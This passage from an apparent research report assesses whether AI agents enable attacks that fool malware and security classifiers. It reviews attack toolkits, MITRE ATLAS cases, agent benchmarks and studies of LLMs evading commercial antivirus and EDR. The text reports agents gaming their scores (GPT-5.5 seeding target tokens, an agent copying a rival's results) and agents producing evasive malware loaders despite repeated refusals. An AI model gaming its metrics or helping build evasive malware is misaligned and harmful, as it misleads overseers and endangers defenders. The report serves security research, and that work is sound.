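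The black-box attack GAMMA adds material from harmless programs to malware. MalConv detected 14% of the files after 10 queries and 12% after 500. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the harmless material rather than the search, and the method is similar to spammers pasting office chatter into their messages. In tests on a larger collection of more recent files, *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* found that GAMMA produced more working files that fooled both MalConv and a second research detector than the other published attacks did. Neither detector is a commercial product with other layers of defense around it.

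Academic users often assume the difficult steps are already done. *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks (2021)* used ART to attack network traffic classifiers and assumed white-box access to them. All the experiments ran on a Windows machine with 16 GB of memory, so computing power was evidently no obstacle.

### What people expected the tools to do

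The toolkits' makers wrote almost entirely about defenders. Demetrio and Biggio wanted analysts to be able to test their detectors and stay ahead of attackers. Microsoft had surveyed 28 organizations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Its own security testers were already using Counterfit on its products. MITRE, however, warns that attackers can weaponize CleverHans, ART and Foolbox.

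People who tested real systems were less sure that the tools mattered much to attackers or defenders. Herbert-Voss (2020), in *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that public discussion had narrowed to gradient-based tricks with pictures of muffins and chihuahuas, which did not reflect the attacks that systems faced. Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, reported on an exercise in which his colleagues attacked the company's own machine-learning systems. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, wrote that the tools and techniques from academic research often fail to meet business needs, and that ordinary access controls and permissions were still the most important protection.

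Even Microsoft's publicity for Counterfit was restrained. The launch announcement quoted Matilda Rhode, an Airbus researcher, on the need to understand where feature-space attacks can be carried over to the problem space. The December announcement included a warning that relying too heavily on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice".

### Criminal use in MITRE's records

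If criminals had been caught using the toolkits, the case ought to appear in ATLAS. Many of its more than 60 case studies are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that they could, including those on Kaspersky's detector, Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter.

Among the first 18 case studies, four describe outsiders who fooled or corrupted a model for purposes of their own:

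- Someone altered a ransomware sample with metame, a program that rewrites code into different forms, and uploaded the variants to a platform that shares files with antivirus companies. Several companies started to classify the variants as ransomware, although most of them would not even run.
- Fraudsters bought photos of people's faces, animated them with commercial-style software and got past the face recognition of a tax system, which let them issue fake invoices.
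- A man photographed himself in wigs to obtain forged driver's licenses, and some of his false claims for unemployment benefits passed the checks of the identity company ID.me.
- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist language.

MITRE does not list any of the toolkits among the tools used in these four attacks, and none of the attacks involved optimization. Only the ransomware case concerned a security classifier of the kind discussed here. The attackers' motive in that case is unclear, since flooding antivirus companies with broken ransomware doesn't directly make money.

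MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. "Demonstrated" means someone has shown that it works on a realistic system, usually in an exercise, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 edition, white-box optimization, black-box optimization and attacks prepared on a surrogate are all "Demonstrated", while manual modification is "Realized".

MITRE marks the use of "Adversarial AI Attack Implementations" as "Realized", but this is not evidence that criminals have used CleverHans, ART or Foolbox, the research libraries named in its description of the technique. The category also covers tools that were not designed for attacking AI, and the real incidents MITRE files there include the ransomware case, which involved metame, and the tax fraud, which involved animated photos.

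The lack of a recorded case in ATLAS is limited evidence that none has occurred, because the catalog depends on what companies and researchers publish. Its priorities have also shifted. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies from their latest project, which expanded coverage of language models and AI agents. A criminal who ran SecML Malware on his own files might well go unrecorded, though a tool on sale to thousands of customers would be harder to miss.

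### What Metasploit supplied

Criminals did take up a toolkit for ordinary hacking, Metasploit. First released in 2003, it is an open-source collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of known flaws in software. Its makers meant it for security testers. A user picks an exploit for a particular product and version, attaches the code to run on the victim's machine, and enters the machine's address. If the exploit works, the user knows immediately because he gets a connection to the machine.

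Microsoft modeled Counterfit's commands and terminology on Metasploit and similar tools, but Counterfit lacks their stock of ready-made attacks on named products. Its built-in targets are small demonstration models that classify handwritten digits, satellite images, film reviews or credit-card transactions, plus one that balances a pole on a cart. To attack any other model, the user has to connect it to Counterfit and check that the chosen attack suits the type of data.

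The difference comes partly from the weaknesses themselves. A software flaw is identical in every copy of the affected version, so one expert can write an exploit that others reuse until the victims update, which they do slowly. An evasive file exploits a model that the vendor can retrain centrally, and the vendor can block the file itself as soon as someone reports it. The classifier equivalent of a Metasploit module would have to generate new working files that evade the current version of a named product, and somebody would have to keep repairing it.

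The attack on Cylance is closer to a conventional exploit. The researchers found that a second model could overrule the main one, so they added characteristics of trusted files to malware to make the second model approve it. Repeating the attack would have taken much less expertise than finding it, at least until Cylance fixed the flaw, and no part of it required computing gradients. Exploits for design mistakes like this may be easier to package for ordinary attackers than optimization-based attacks.

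### Two readings of the record

The central algorithms have been free, documented and fairly easy to run for a decade, yet there is no known case of a criminal using these libraries against a security classifier. The simplest explanation is that skill was never the obstacle, and that attackers either had no access to the detectors or had easier tricks that worked. SecML Malware strengthens this explanation because it even handles the file format and keeps the program working. It had about 100 downloads a month in 2021, and Demetrio and Biggio knew of its use in other research.

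But the toolkits may automate only the easy part of an attack. The researchers who beat Kaspersky's detector had to take software apart, build a dataset and train good surrogate models. In the Proofpoint case, researchers noticed that the filter left its scores in email headers, and used them to train a copy of the model. Few ordinary attackers could do either, and a library that computes gradients would not have helped them start.

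These cases also show that an attacker with enough skill can sometimes create the access that others lack, although much of that skill has nothing to do with machine learning. Proofpoint had not offered outsiders a way to query its model, but the researchers found one. In another exercise in ATLAS, Microsoft's team entered the company's network with a valid account, stole the model by conventional means and then prepared a white-box attack offline.

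The second reading fits the evidence better, though the first is partly right. Attackers have been able to download tools that run the optimization since 2016, so inability to run it can't be what has held them back. They may still lack the skill for the whole job. An AI assistant that only made these libraries easier to use would repeat what Counterfit did in 2021. A coding agent would change more if it could study a product, build a surrogate and repair broken files, even if it still took the attack algorithm from a published library.

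## Whether AI agents can do an adversarial machine-learning expert's work

Attack libraries left most of an expert's work to the user. The argument's second premise is that AI can now do that work. Researchers have tested this directly, but on academic models rather than commercial detectors.

### An expert directing GPT-4

In 2023, a language model could already write the code for an attack if an expert told it what to write. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write code to attack AI-Guardian, a defense for image classifiers that a leading security conference had just accepted. AI-Guardian puts a secret pattern on each image before classifying it, and its creators assumed that attackers could not learn the pattern. The attack recovered the pattern from the classifier's outputs and then used standard gradient methods. In the final test, 92%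 of the altered images got the wrong label Carlini had chosen, which made the defense 8% robust, compared with the 98% its creators had claimed.

GPT-4 wrote all the attack algorithms, and Carlini edited the code by hand only to fix simple bugs when that was quicker. But he chose the target, because its published results looked impossible to him. For example, the AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks rarely succeeded even if they could replace the central 90% of an image. He also decided what to try and in what order. Some of his ideas were bad, and GPT-4 wrote working code for them anyway. It never responded to an unclear instruction with a question, and it kept repeating errors he had already corrected. Carlini had no doubt that he would have finished sooner by writing the code himself.

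He compared this with an earlier project in which he advised four undergraduates who had never worked on such attacks. They broke several defenses, and he wrote none of the code for their experiments either. In both projects, beginners or a machine could do the programming, and the scarce skill was knowing which defenses were weak and how to attack them.

### A benchmark of 75 defenses

Carlini suggested that a later model might write the code, fix the bugs and run the experiments by itself. In 2025 he and four colleagues from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether a model could do this. It consists of 75 defenses for image classifiers, which an agent has to break without human help.

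To find defenses, the researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a research archive over ten years. They narrowed these down to 211 that described distinct defenses and came with code. Most of that code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The remaining 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations, since some had more than one. The other 24 defenses come from a Google self-study course, whose authors had rewritten published defenses to be as easy to analyze as possible. Even the 51 are probably tidier than most research code, because the researchers dropped everything they could not run themselves.

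For each defense, the agent can use the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, with no pixel changed by more than a fixed amount. A short program then counts how many the classifier still labels correctly. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half of what it was on the original images, so a classifier that was right 90% of the time must drop below 45%.

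Unlike most expert work, the agent's attacks can be scored with a count, so no expert has to read its reasoning or judge its method. The agent can run the same count while it works to see at once whether a change to its code helped. Breaking these defenses is also real research that specialists publish papers on. They tend to break eight or ten defenses per paper, because their colleagues do not consider a single break much of a contribution.

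### Results from 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 each received the paper and code for every defense, but none produced a successful attack, even with eight tries. When the models could see error messages and revise their code up to 30 times, they broke three defenses between them. Agents designed for general programming did little better.

The researchers therefore built an agent for this task that divides the attack into four stages and checks each before moving on. They published the first results in March 2025. The July edition of *AutoAdvExBench* added a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of several agents.

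| Agent | Published | Research code (51 defenses) | Exercises (24 defenses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble | July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

Every agent did far better on the exercises than on the defenses in research code, although the exercises contain the same kinds of defense. Exercise scores also did not reliably predict how well an agent would do on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defenses in research code.

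The March edition of *AutoAdvExBench* also records how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with each of the 51 research defenses:

| Stage | Defenses that passed it |
|---|---|
| Get the defended classifier to run in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Take one gradient step that fools it on some images | 13 |
| Repeat the step until the attack succeeds | 11 |

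Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before any adversarial machine learning. Many defenses process images with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into the form the later stages need. Some defenses add random noise, and the agent rejected correct conversions of these because the outputs did not match exactly. Old code caused the most trouble, and no model broke any of the sixteen defenses that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have and spent most of their time on the resulting errors.

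The failures at the next two stages had more to do with adversarial machine learning. Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, which an expert would replace with an approximation. In one case, the agent wrote a replacement that just added up the pixels, so the gradient it computed was worthless. When a gradient was misleading, the agent never found the cause.

Other researchers had already broken some of the 51 defenses and published their attacks. Carlini and his colleagues worried that models might have memorized these attacks, so they tried giving the agent the attack paper. Its success rate did not improve significantly. Giving it the paper on the defense did not help either and sometimes made things worse. The agent apparently got stuck on earlier steps, such as getting the classifier to label an image, before the information became relevant.

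In 2023 an expert supplied the ideas, and GPT-4's code was mostly good enough. In 2025 experts again supplied the four-stage plan, but agents working alone failed largely at ordinary software work. If that was the main obstacle, agents should succeed more often at attacking defenses as they get better at programming in general.

### How much the 2025 figures say about current models

There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. The public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even Opus 4 is now several generations old, so 37% is not an upper limit on what current agents can do.

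Related tests suggest that the best AI agents have improved greatly since the first edition of *AutoAdvExBench*. That edition described its best score of 21% as in line with the 17% that agents achieved on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles written for human professionals. *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model solved every Cybench challenge. The model also scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in existing software.

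Cybench consists of exercises, though, and the 2025 results give reason not to infer too much from exercises. The more demanding *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working exploits. With a two-hour limit per task and the standard protections against exploits switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the protections on substantially reduced the success rates, but some attacks still worked.

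Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page provides further evidence from a mathematical attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos improved on the best-known attack in 60 hours, effectively halving the strength of the scheme's keys.

None of these tests involved fooling a classifier, but they do cover handling unfamiliar software and working out why an attack fails, the two things that held agents back in 2025. A current agent would very likely beat 37% by a wide margin.

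### Agents that improve on published algorithms

The agents in AutoAdvExBench only had to apply known methods. *Claudini* (2026), by researchers in Tübingen and London and at MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tested whether agents could invent better ones. Its main experiment is an abstract puzzle. A program randomly picks ten tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and an attack algorithm has to find a 15-token input that makes the model produce exactly those ten. The targets are gibberish, so an algorithm can only succeed by searching well.

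The score, called the loss, measures how unlikely the model considers the target. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first required token, *p*₂ to the second and so on, the loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_{10}\right).$$

A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. A loss of 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 89% per token, and a loss of 2.12 to about 12%.

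The researchers gave each agent 33 published algorithms with their scores, a scoring program and access to graphics chips. The agent then repeatedly proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, ran it and read the score. For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program to search for better settings for the 25 best published algorithms, with 100 trials for each. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best of these tuned algorithms with its sixth version.

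| On the model Qwen-2.5-7B | Loss on practice targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6's algorithm | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's algorithm | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5's algorithm | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| A leading published algorithm, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1's algorithm | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| The same published algorithm, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, did as well as the best closed model in the test. Anyone can download and run it, so no company can cut off a user who misuses it. GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, did not even match the tuned algorithm.

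The gains were uneven. Across five language models, the algorithm from Opus 4.6 had an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned algorithm. On one of the five, Llama-2-7B, its loss was 4.49, higher than that of several published algorithms, although the agent had used that model during development. *Claudini* also reports that the agents' algorithms outperformed earlier ones in tests on a safety filter.

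Most of the progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination of two earlier methods. New ideas were rare, and most of them were ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect this was partly due to their setup, in which the agents could only test an idea by running a complete attack. A criminal would not need new ideas, however, because a competent combination of old methods would be enough.

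### The value of a library

The researchers also ran the experiment with only one published algorithm to start from, though the agents could still search the internet.

| Agent | Best loss with all 33 algorithms | Best loss with one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The library raised the typical probability per token from about 12% to 89% for Opus 4.6 and from about 0.2% to 35% for GPT-5.5. When they had only one algorithm, Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a second model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the original algorithm's settings.

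This seems to conflict with AutoAdvExBench, where the published attack did not help. The models in Claudini were newer, which may explain some of the difference. The agents also got different kinds of help. Those in Claudini got working code in a common format, with a score for every method, while those in AutoAdvExBench got a paper that they would have had to turn into code for an awkward system they could barely run.

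That makes the open-source toolkits more important than their record so far suggests. Ordinary attackers may have had little use for a collection of algorithms, but an agent can read and run them all and combine the best parts. A good collection for a particular kind of target saves every agent that later uses it a large part of the work.

### Computing power and money

Claudini gave each attack in its main comparison a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A graphics chip of the kind used in data centers can perform roughly 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so one attack takes

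$$\frac{10^{17}}{10^{14}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}.$$

Developing the algorithm takes longer. If an agent tries 100 versions on five targets each, using the full budget every time, that makes 500 attacks and about 139 hours on one chip. The researchers gave each agent five chips, which would cut the time to 28 hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the whole development run costs about $280, and each later attack costs less than 60 cents. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions that cost between $20 and $200.

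The agents in the first edition of *AutoAdvExBench* were even cheaper. An attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, on a machine with a single graphics chip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research defenses, so each success cost about $4.

So computing power is a small barrier, at least when the attacker has a copy of the model. Most malware and phishing classifiers are also much smaller than the language models in Claudini, so each step of a search should take less computation. Without a copy, the attacker is limited mainly by how many queries the security product allows, and more computing power doesn't raise that limit.

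AI agents may save less expert time than they seem to. Carlini wrote that an expert typically needs only a few hours to break a published defense. Before 2023, a criminal group that wanted such an attack would have had to find a willing expert, but not employ one for long. This is another sign that cost alone did not keep organized crime from using optimized attacks. An agent that costs a few dollars is a bigger change for an ordinary attacker who knows no such expert.

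### What people still supplied

The three studies differ in how much the AI did by itself.

| | AI-Guardian, 2023 | AutoAdvExBench, 2025 | Claudini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the target | Expert | Experts | Experts |
| Access to the target | Undefended model, plus queries to the defended one | Complete code and model | Complete model |
| Planned the attack | Expert | Experts set the stages, agent did the rest | Agent, using published algorithms |
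| Wrote the code | GPT-4, with small fixes by the expert | Agent | Agent |
| Judged the result | Expert | Program | Program, with experts watching for tricks |

Within three years, agents had taken over almost all of the planning and programming. Premise 2 holds for this part of an expert's work. An agent can choose a method, run it, find out why it fails and improve it, if it has white-box access and a score that measures how close it is to succeeding.

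Access to the target model did not get harder from one study to the next. *Claudini* notes that its algorithms work only with gradients from the target model and says the potential for serious misuse is therefore limited. The studies also avoided the problem-space difficulties through their choice of targets, since none of the altered inputs was a program or page that had to keep working.

In Claudini, every attempt produced an exact score, so even slight improvements were visible. That score may be the hardest part of the setup for an attacker to replace, because a deployed detector may not give outsiders such precise feedback. A surrogate model would, but an agent that gets better at fooling the surrogate may not get better at fooling the detector.

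An agent's score can be misleading. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start its search from an input that already contained the ten target tokens. Its loss on new targets fell to 0.04, lower than any other agent's, although its search algorithm had not improved. The researchers noticed, told the agent to stop and left the result out of the main comparison. In another run, an agent discovered that a rival agent was using the same chips and began to copy the rival's solutions. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

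A shortcut would be a problem for a criminal only if it worked on the surrogate but not on the real product, and he might not find out until the attack failed. Carlini could tell from a paper that AI-Guardian's results were implausible, but someone without that background would probably accept a good score at face value unless the agent warned him.

The setup is getting simpler, however. In 2025, researchers had to build a special agent to have any real success. Claudini used commercial coding tools with written instructions, a scoring program and a folder of algorithms, and its code is public. To use that package on a security classifier, someone would have to substitute a different model, write a new scoring program and add rules that keep the altered file working. A current agent might be able to do much of this, given what such agents now achieve with unfamiliar software. The stages that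 stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet involved similar work.

The three studies don't show whether a novice could get an agent to do this work, because specialists ran all three and none compared novices with and without an agent.

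## Language models against malware detectors: laboratory results and the access they assume

The agents in AutoAdvExBench and Claudini had complete access to their targets. Attackers rarely have that access to a commercial malware detector, so experiments on malware detectors are a better test of premise 3, the claim that ordinary attackers can get the access, money and computing power they need.

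### Scores and verdicts

A commercial antivirus product usually reports only whether a file is malicious, but many research attacks also need a score. Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, lists eleven earlier black-box attacks on Windows malware detectors, eight of which need scores, a requirement Rigaki calls unrealistic for antivirus products. None of this earlier work limited the number of queries, although a vendor may notice or slow down someone who keeps submitting slightly different versions of one file.

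An attacker who can see a detector's score can tell whether a change made a file look less malicious, even if the file is still detected. For example, if the detection threshold is 0.5 and a change lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.80, the attacker can keep the change and build on it. If the detector returned only a verdict, the attacker would see "malicious" both times and couldn't tell that the change had helped.

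*Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2024), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is an early example of using a language model to evade a detector whose scores are available. Unit 42 had the model rewrite malicious JavaScript, code that runs in web pages, using one known method of disguising code at a time. After each round, a program simulated the new versions, discarded any that behaved differently from the original, and kept the one that the company's own detector scored lowest. This changed the detector's verdict to harmless for 88% of a few hundred scripts. In the one case that Unit 42 describes in detail, three rewrites cut the score from almost 1 to below 0.01.

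Unit 42 also uploaded that script to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Thirteen engines had flagged the original, but none flagged the rewritten script, even four days later. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) reports a smaller effect from rewriting only one function of a Python malware sample. Detections fell from 28 of 63 engines to 12 with one compressed code model and to 9 with another. Each result comes from a single file. VirusTotal also mostly examines files without running them, so EDR might still have stopped both programs.

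Unit 42 could read the scores because its company owned the detector. When the company added 10,000 rewritten scripts from the attack to the training data, the detector caught 10% more of the real malicious scripts from later years.

### Copying the detector

An attacker who gets only verdicts from a detector can use them to train a surrogate model and read scores from that. *The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) describes an attack that uses a surrogate to evade a detector. MEME contains no language model. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tried changes to malware files, received a reward when a file passed as harmless, and adjusted its behavior accordingly. MEME queried the target detector 2,048 times, trained the surrogate on the answers and a public dataset, and practiced on the surrogate, which it could query without limit.

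The targets were three research classifiers and Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. MEME evaded them with 32 to 73% of the files it had not seen before, depending on the target. It evaded Defender 59% of the time, but random changes did so 40% of the time, so learning added about 19 percentage points. Defender only scanned the files and had no internet connection. Rigaki and Garcia chose changes that should leave a program working, but did not report running the modified files.

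MEME's surrogates gave the same verdict as the research classifiers on 97 to 99% of files. This does not guarantee that an attack on the surrogate will work on the target, because the surrogate may be wrong about the few files near the decision boundary, which are the ones that matter to the attacker. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) reports how often files modified by MAB-Malware, another attack based on reinforcement learning, evaded a second detector after evading the first. The rate was more than 80% between research classifiers, but at most 7% between research classifiers and commercial antivirus products. Commercial products add signatures and hand-written rules, which a surrogate trained on file features may not reproduce.

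Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, tested a surrogate that the attacker doesn't have to train. Their system, LAMLAD, uses two language models. One receives a list of a malicious Android app's features, such as the permissions it requests, and adds a harmless-looking feature. The other classifies the new list as malware or benign and gives its reasons, which the first uses to choose its next change. Both can look up Android's public documentation. The models recognized malware about as well as conventional classifiers with this documentation, but with only around 80% accuracy without it.

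LAMLAD needed about three attempts per app on average to get past the second language model, or between 2.6 and 4.4 depending on which models filled the two roles. The real target received only the finished list, so LAMLAD needed no queries to it to prepare the attack. LAMLAD evaded three research detectors up to 97% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for the better of two earlier methods, neither of which used language models.

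The attacker in this experiment had to know which features the detectors used, which attackers usually don't know about a commercial product. LAMLAD altered only lists of app features, and nobody built the matching apps. Those apps should in principle still work, because LAMLAD only added features. When Lan and Nait-Abdesselam retrained the detectors with 200 of the altered lists, LAMLAD's success rate fell by more than 30% on average.

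### Programs that get past commercial products

Kyle Avery of Outflank, a company that simulates attacks for its clients, let a language model learn directly from Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial EDR product for companies. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes the resulting small model, Dante-7B, which writes loaders, programs that start a hidden malicious payload. Avery first trained an open-weight model on programming examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote seven programs for each of 455 tasks. A test system checked whether each program worked on an unprotected computer. For working programs, the model received more reward when Defender raised fewer and milder alerts.

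The finished model wrote a working program that caused no alerts in just over 8% of attempts. The general-purpose models that Avery tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse. The two training stages took 13 and 56 hours on eight data-center graphics chips. *Training Specialist Models*, Avery's (2025) slides for a conference talk, lists their costs as $250 and $1,100. According to OODA Loop's *AI Malware Can Now Evade Microsoft Defender* (2025), Avery told a reporter that the whole project took three months and cost about $1,500. Most criminals could find the money, but an ordinary attacker could not do the three months of specialist work. Outflank published the model, though not the code that trained it, so an ordinary attacker could still use it.

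Avery's examples included no program known to evade the product, and he wrote none himself. He concluded that someone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product. That claim strongly supports premise 2, but the person would still have to build the test system, which required much of Avery's expertise.

By 2026, agents could get past some products without special training. In *Mutate to Bypass*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a team of cooperating agents on seven commercial products. The agents got past all seven at least sometimes, and their highest success rate was 90%, against Windows Defender. The agents used a collection of published techniques and detection rules, which four security experts had checked. Access to this collection raised the success rates of small open-weight models from 27–53% to 43–83%.

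*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the task into a benchmark. An agent receives a payload and has to write a loader that starts it on a Windows computer protected by one of six security products. The program must stay running, connect to the attacker's server, carry out a command and transfer a file in both directions. Five cheap models each tried three payloads against every product, for 90 runs in total. They succeeded in 71, many in under 15 minutes.

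In three of the 18 combinations, the payload got through without any disguise. In the other 15, the agents succeeded in 61 of 75 runs, or 81%. Windows Defender let a program through in all 15 runs, and Bitdefender in only five. The models' safety training rarely stopped the agents. Agents declined to continue in four runs, and one of those agents produced a working program after declining 35 times.

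These agents also had a ready-made library of known techniques, which helped a great deal, as one did in Claudini. Without it, the best model's successes fell from 17 of 18 to 13, and another model's fell from 15 to 9. Even without the library, cheap models succeeded in at least half of their runs.

Chester (2026), of the security company SpecterOps, reports in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* that agents help experts too, greatly speeding up the work of finding out how endpoint products detect attacks locally. Vendors also do much of their detection remotely, however.

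The main experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Target | Access | Altered program shown to work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2024 | The company's own JavaScript detector | Scores | Yes, in simulation | 88% of verdicts changed |
| Rigaki and Garcia, 2023 | Three research classifiers and Microsoft Defender, offline | Verdicts from 2,048 queries | Not reported | 32–73% evasion, 59% for Defender |
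| Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025 | Three research detectors for Android | Knowledge of the features | No app built | Up to 97% evasion |
| Outflank, 2025 | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Own copies and their alerts | Yes | No alert in over 8% of attempts |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Six commercial endpoint products | Own copies and a report on which checks failed | Yes | Not stopped in 71 of 90 runs |

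The highest percentage in the table comes from the experiment least like a real attack. Outflank's 8% is in some ways more serious, because those programs worked and triggered no alerts at all from a product that companies use.

### What an 8% success rate means

Each attempt with Outflank's model costs a fraction of a cent, so an attacker can afford to fail often. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.08, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts per success is

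$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{0.08} = 12.5.$$

The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.92ⁿ. Eight attempts give a 49% chance. To reach 90%, the attacker needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.92} \approx 27.6,$$

which means 28 attempts, still for well under a dollar.

Suppose an attacker wants a single program that gets past two products, each of which misses 8% of his attempts. If the products fail independently, both miss the same program with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, so he would need about 156 attempts on average.

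The products may miss more of the same programs than this assumes. If they check for similar things, a program that evades one will usually evade the other. In the extreme case, the same 8% of programs evade both, and the attacker needs only 12.5 attempts on average. The script that went from 13 detections to none on VirusTotal suggests that some real products do miss the same programs. But a change that hides a program from one product may cause another to detect it. The attacker then needs more than 156 attempts, or no single program will evade both. One payload in BypassGym got past Bitdefender undisguised, yet three of the four agents that tried to disguise it never got it through. The disguise may have triggered detection, although some of these agents' programs may have been broken.

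Repeated attempts on one product are not necessarily independent either. A model could average 8% by always succeeding on 8% of tasks and always failing on the rest, in which case repeating a failed task would never help. Outflank's model did not behave this way, since Outflank found that eight attempts at each task improved reliability substantially. An agent that learns from its failures should do better than the formula predicts, but its later chances get worse if the defender learns from them too.

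This assumes that the attacker can tell which of his 28 programs works. If he can test them in private, he can discard the 27 failures and send the one that caused no alert. If he can only test them on victims, each attempt has a 92% chance of failing or raising an alarm. A criminal who sends malware to thousands of unrelated people might accept that, but one who has spent weeks getting into a single company might lose that access on the first attempt.

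### What automation does not supply

To test in private, an attacker needs a copy of the product. Windows includes an antivirus program, and anyone can buy the consumer products. EDR is harder to get because vendors sell it mainly to companies, but criminals do get it, and Sophos has found one of their testing labs. An AI agent can operate such a lab but can't supply the license. Attackers can't install a copy of a filter that runs only on its owner's servers, such as Facebook's spam defenses. Even with the right product, an attacker has to guess how the victim has configured it.

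The attacker also needs a reliable way to tell whether he has succeeded. BypassGym counts a program as successful if the product neither blocks nor terminates it, even if the product silently records an alert. Yuan and colleagues defend this because products don't report all their alerts consistently, and because an attacker may care only whether his commands work. That is reasonable for a thief who needs two minutes, but an attacker who needs two weeks fails if an analyst reads the alert the next morning. Outflank used a stricter test, in which an alert counted as failure, and could read every alert. This is one reason its success rate was only 8%, while BypassGym reports 15 out of 15 against Windows Defender. The other reasons are that Outflank attacked Microsoft's EDR product rather than the ordinary antivirus program, and that its model was a year older.

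When a product does stop a program, it usually names a generic threat and gives no reason, as Yuan and colleagues noted in *Mutate to Bypass*. The benchmark tested how much this matters. Two models each made 18 runs under three conditions:

| Feedback from the protected computer | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Pass or fail, with further attempts | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
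| A report on which checks failed, with further attempts | 15 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Further attempts did not help when the only feedback was pass or fail. Detailed reports helped a little, but with 18 runs per condition, a difference of one to three successes could be chance. The test system was also fragile, because Bitdefender sometimes traced an attack back to the researchers' testing software and deleted that too. Yuan and colleagues had planned for this and counted such tests as failures, but an amateur might have mistaken the lack of a response for success.

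Finally, an attacker needs secrecy. Modern endpoint products report what they see to the vendor, so each test can reveal what the attacker is preparing. The attacker can disconnect the product from the internet, but is then testing a weaker product. Rigaki and Garcia (2022) measured the difference with four unnamed commercial antivirus products. They trained surrogates on 4,000 verdicts from each product, then used the surrogates to alter malware with GAMMA, the attack that adds material from harmless programs. They scanned the altered files with the products offline, then online.

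| Product | Unaltered malware detected, offline | Online | Altered malware detected, offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99% | 48% | 83% |
| 4 | 83% | 99.9% | 77% | 99.8% |

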